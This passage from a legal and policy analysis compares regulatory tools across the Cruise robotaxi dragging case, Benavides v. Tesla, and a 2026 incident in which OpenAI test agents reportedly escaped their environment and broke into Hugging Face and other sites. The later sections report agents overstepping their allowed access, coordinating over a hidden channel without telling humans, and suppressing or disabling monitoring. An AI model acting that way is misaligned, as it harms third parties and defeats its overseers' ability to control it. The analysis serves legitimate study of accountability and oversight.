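| NHTSA | a video call in which the dragging did not play, then a written report that omitted it | 3 October |
| DMV | a video that, by the DMV's account, ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| CPUC | a phone call that omitted the dragging | 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport departments | the full video and a discussion of the dragging, by Cruise's account | shown on 3 October |

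In its order, the California DMV (2023) states that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, which JNY Law's *What to Know* identifies as NHTSA. Cruise's employees recalled playing the full video for the DMV, but Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version they had shown. Cruise clearly left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, and first described it in an update on 3 November.

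The written reports therefore failed at their main purpose, and extra time did not improve them. Regulators learned the truth from a recording and from talking to one another. The duty to report still mattered because it made the omission itself a violation, so NHTSA and the prosecutors could act on it without first proving that the car was unsafe.

### From suspension to prosecution

| Date | Time since the crash | What happened | Payment |
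|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | 22 days | the DMV suspended both driverless permits | none |
| 7 November 2023 | 36 days | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars | none |
| by June 2024 | under 9 months | Cruise settled with the injured woman | $8 million, reportedly |
| June 2024 | over 8 months | the CPUC penalised Cruise for withholding information | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | almost a year | NHTSA and Cruise agreed a consent order | $1.5 million |
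| November 2024 | 13 months | Cruise made an agreement with federal prosecutors | $500,000 |

The suspension was the first measure that forced Cruise to stop an activity. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. According to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), Cruise also lost its authority to carry passengers without a driver, because that authority depended on the DMV permit. It could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

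The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full video. It could move that quickly because it was suspending a permit it had issued, so it did not have to persuade a judge that another accident was likely.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) describes the recall, which came two weeks later. Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars over the internet, and it had to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. The recall addressed the fault but could not restore the permits, because the DMV had also objected to information Cruise had left out.

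The penalties came much later. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise then raised its offer to the full $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowable. SFist (2024) reports that the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation.

The reporting and meeting requirements in NHTSA's consent order with Cruise were probably more useful than the penalty. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements, and meet with the agency every quarter. NHTSA could extend these terms by a year.

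Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise admitted doing so. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, explains that they deferred the prosecution for three years. Prosecutors could take the charge to court if Cruise broke its promises, which included a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

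The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, all of which went to governments. The injured woman was compensated through the settlement, which SFist reported as $8 million, almost four times the total penalties. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided how much of her injury was caused by the first driver, the Cruise car's initial impact or the dragging.

### Who ended the service?

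The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars in California, but no regulator ordered the company to stop everywhere. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise itself halted driverless operations nationwide after California acted. In December 2024, GM announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

This was a commercial decision, because Cruise could apply to have the indefinite suspension lifted, and its rival Waymo kept operating under the same Californian rules. But the suspension probably made the decision easier, because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service while Waymo expanded. The fines and the settlement can hardly have mattered much on their own, because together they came to about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise.

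### Would the same tools work on a general-purpose model?

The DMV's strongest tool was its power to suspend Cruise's permit, and no American or European regulator has a similar permit to suspend for a general-purpose model. The nearest equivalents are the European Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal and the emergency powers proposed in AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act. Suspending a popular model could also disrupt thousands of businesses at once, whereas passengers could take another taxi when Cruise's cars stopped.

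The software repair has a closer equivalent in advanced AI, since a developer can update a model it hosts much as Cruise updated its cars. But no developer can update every copy of a model with open weights, as Cruise could with its 950 cars.

The injury was also easy to trace to Cruise. The accident happened at a known time and place, emergency crews found the woman under the car, and the car's cameras had recorded it. But the hospital in the earlier example might not know which model had entered its network. Logs on the developer's servers could provide similar evidence to the cameras, but only if the developer kept them and an outsider could obtain them.

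The Cruise case is better evidence for access to records than for faster written reports. Under SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline, the first report would have been due about 17 October, when the DMV already had the full video. A shorter deadline would help, but Cruise met a one-day deadline with a report that omitted the most important fact, the dragging. AB 1's proposal to place state evaluators inside large developers looks more promising. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, so an evaluator there would probably have heard about it too.

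The overlap between regulators also helped. NHTSA had the full video ten days before the DMV did, but the DMV was first to take the cars off the road. If Congress displaces state powers over AI, there will be no state regulator to act first, and the federal regulator will have to move faster than NHTSA did to make up for the loss.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury played a large part in another case about automated driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

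Autopilot needed no permit like Cruise's because a human remained in charge of the car. Regulators eventually acted on it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention, but a recall does not compensate victims.

According to Electrek (2026), Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company 33 per cent responsible for an Autopilot crash. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million, about 115 times the penalties that Cruise paid. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, while the DMV took 22 days to act in the Cruise case.

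The lawsuit also uncovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and Judge Beth Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. As with Cruise, the company held the best record of the accident and outsiders had to obtain it, but here that took years of litigation.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed a brief supporting the company, lists the appeal as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive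 damages, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Evidence that a company hid data during a lawsuit does not rebut that argument, because punitive damages are supposed to punish the conduct that caused the harm.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. If "net" means Tesla's share of the compensation, the $200 million punitive award would fall to about $128 million. If the court counted all $129 million of compensation, the limit would be $387 million and the award could stand.

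The verdict may already be changing how Tesla handles other claims, although the appeal is still undecided. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla has sped up its settlements since the verdict, including a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver.

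## How have they worked since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Cruise and Tesla caused harm with products that people were already using. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No trial has tested the evidence, so the public record is mostly what the companies have admitted and what people suing them allege.

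### Rules on release, and a model still in testing

Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was "even more capable" when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working on OpenAI's own tests, not for a customer. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which does not include running it in an internal test.

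Tougher release rules would probably not have covered the incident either. SB 1047 would have banned some internal use, but not evaluation, and California's proposed SB 27 would also let developers evaluate a new model immediately. A regulator with the power to approve every release might still have been waiting for the results of tests like these. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to a model in development, but its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted the incident. An order would have come too late anyway, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

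OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, which is the kind of test regulators want developers to run. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the lawsuits alleges OpenAI did this without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. Testing without safeguards is useful, but it makes secure containment much more important. A law that requires such tests without setting a standard for containing them could therefore add to the danger.

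### Did SB 53 require a report?

Hugging Face reported a security incident in mid-July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the failures that led to the breach (Washenko, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released an independent report the same day. It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to tell the state anything.

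Nobody has reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so any duty to report under SB 53 would depend on its clause about models that deceive their developer and increase catastrophic risk. The lawsuit alleges that about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to communicate with one another and, citing METR, that they did not try to notify humans. OpenAI could reply that keeping quiet is not deception, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. It would have more trouble using the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because these tests measured hacking.

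A later disclosure fits the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request does not bind the company to anything until legislators act, and its response to AB 1 will show how much strengthening it accepts.

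### The AI Office's questions

The AI Act lets European officials ask for information without waiting for an incident report. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

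Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. A formal request should get fuller answers, since the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

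### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents. On this reading, the Commission could investigate a chatbot that gave a customer a dangerous answer, but not an unreleased model that attacked the customer's computers.

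People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a different reading, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The developer's offence would be failing to assess and reduce the risk, rather than running the test. The Act's text gives this reading some support. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission about a large model can also begin long before release. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act ignored everything before a model reached the market.

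But the exemption explicitly mentions testing, and a court may be reluctant to let a general duty override it. The Commission would have an easier case against a model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only what happens before then. This may matter here, because Alspach describes only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased, while PYMNTS calls the models responsible "pre-release". The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe a planned trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit an escaped agent very well.

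The Commission has two further problems. The first is that Article 55 concerns systemic risk in the Union, which may be why officials asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations there. An attack on one European website would be fairly weak evidence of a Union-wide risk, but a developer repeatedly losing control of its models would be stronger evidence. The second is that the duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that a fine for what it did in July would be retroactive, though that argument would be harder to make against an order under Article 93 to improve containment from now on.

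### What Hugging Face lost and what it asked for

OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), describes how the agents went from a foothold in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The lawsuit also alleges that the agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Neither company seems to have published an estimate of what the attack cost.

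Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Neither company appears to have announced a payment since. Delangue wanted the computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences against cyberattacks, so the $100 million is not a measure of the loss.

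The models also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's lawsuit lists incidents at RubyGems, which distributes software, the Wikimedia Foundation, a German site called DseWiki and Australian government websites. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees may have suffered harm, but a court would want to know what each had lost.

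Hugging Face could still sue. California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, lets the owner of a computer claim damages from an intruder, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed. The owner has at least three years to sue, so Hugging Face can wait until July 2029. It would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Delangue's statement that he saw "no malicious intent" could make that harder, although a person can act knowingly without malice. A negligence claim would require proof of carelessness rather than knowledge. In either case, section 1714.46 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents had caused the harm on their own.

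Hugging Face has made no claim, even though it knows who attacked it and the attacker has admitted the attack and can afford to pay. It may have commercial reasons to avoid a fight with a leading developer. Whatever its reasons, its restraint shows that liability is limited by a victim's willingness to sue, as well as by bankruptcy and hidden causes.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September because Hugging Face had not done so. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly entering Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

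LASST did not own the computers, so it cannot claim damages under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue a business for breaking another law. A private plaintiff can get an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and sometimes its own money back, but not damages, which partly explains why LASST did not ask for them.

The plaintiff must also have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the break-in. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count if an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI will probably argue that the briefings were part of the same campaign as the lawsuit,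 because LASST's business is litigation.

If LASST clears that hurdle, much will depend on the word "knowingly". Section 1714.46 removes one defence but does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness" by employees or officers. The complaint's best evidence is its timeline. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If so, OpenAI had a warning. A court might find that OpenAI was careless to restart so soon, but not that it knew what would follow.

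The order that LASST wants has the same weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI says it did not know about the July attack until Hugging Face told it, so it could say the same about a later attack and claim to have obeyed the order. LASST also asks for a vague ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. An order that specified how OpenAI must isolate its tests and who must monitor them would be easier to enforce.

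Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the break-in a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, filed the state's own case in the same court on 16 November. He sues on behalf of the people of California, so he does not have to show that the state lost anything. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

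The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of these tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's account of what OpenAI said, and the opening of the complaint does not explain how serious each case was.

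The claim about misleading the public looks easier to prove than LASST's claim about hacking. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI knew about the break-in. The two sides will argue about what OpenAI promised and whether its controls matched the promise.

Public nuisance is less predictable. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a large number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. They later settled for $305 million. But lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas much of California's case concerns what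 OpenAI's future tests might do. The state will argue that more than 80 losses of control make the danger continuing rather than speculative.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the orders the state wants: an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face. Their total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it counted a million Californians who read misleading assurances, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have sometimes accepted high counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted misleading communications about pelvic implants as separate violations.

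OpenAI answers that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable objection about fairness, given Anthropic's own disclosure, but a company usually can't defend itself by saying its competitors have the same problem. In another suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits seek an injunction against OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

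OpenAI also told Boone that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Those steps could help it in court, because a judge who thinks the danger has passed has less reason to issue an injunction. California disputes how open the company has been. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint alleges that he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

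Neither case has reached trial. OpenAI can first ask the court to dismiss them on legal grounds, for example by arguing that LASST lacks standing or that the claims go beyond the limits of public nuisance. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal records that neither the August report nor the subpoena has produced.

### Results by December 2026

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while officials were investigating it and plaintiffs were suing it, so the threat of legal action may have contributed. But the company also had its reputation and customers to protect, and no law had yet forced it to make a particular change.

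| Source of pressure | Information | Money | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules | nothing yet | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| SB 53's assessment and reporting duties | no publicly known report on the break-in | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| EU AI Act's assessment duties | replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission is assessing | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| Liability | nothing yet | no known compensation or claim by Hugging Face | nothing yet |
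| Corrective orders | a limited response to California's subpoena | nothing yet | no known court order |
| OpenAI's voluntary steps | public statement in July, technical report in August | no known payment | stronger safeguards, by its own account |
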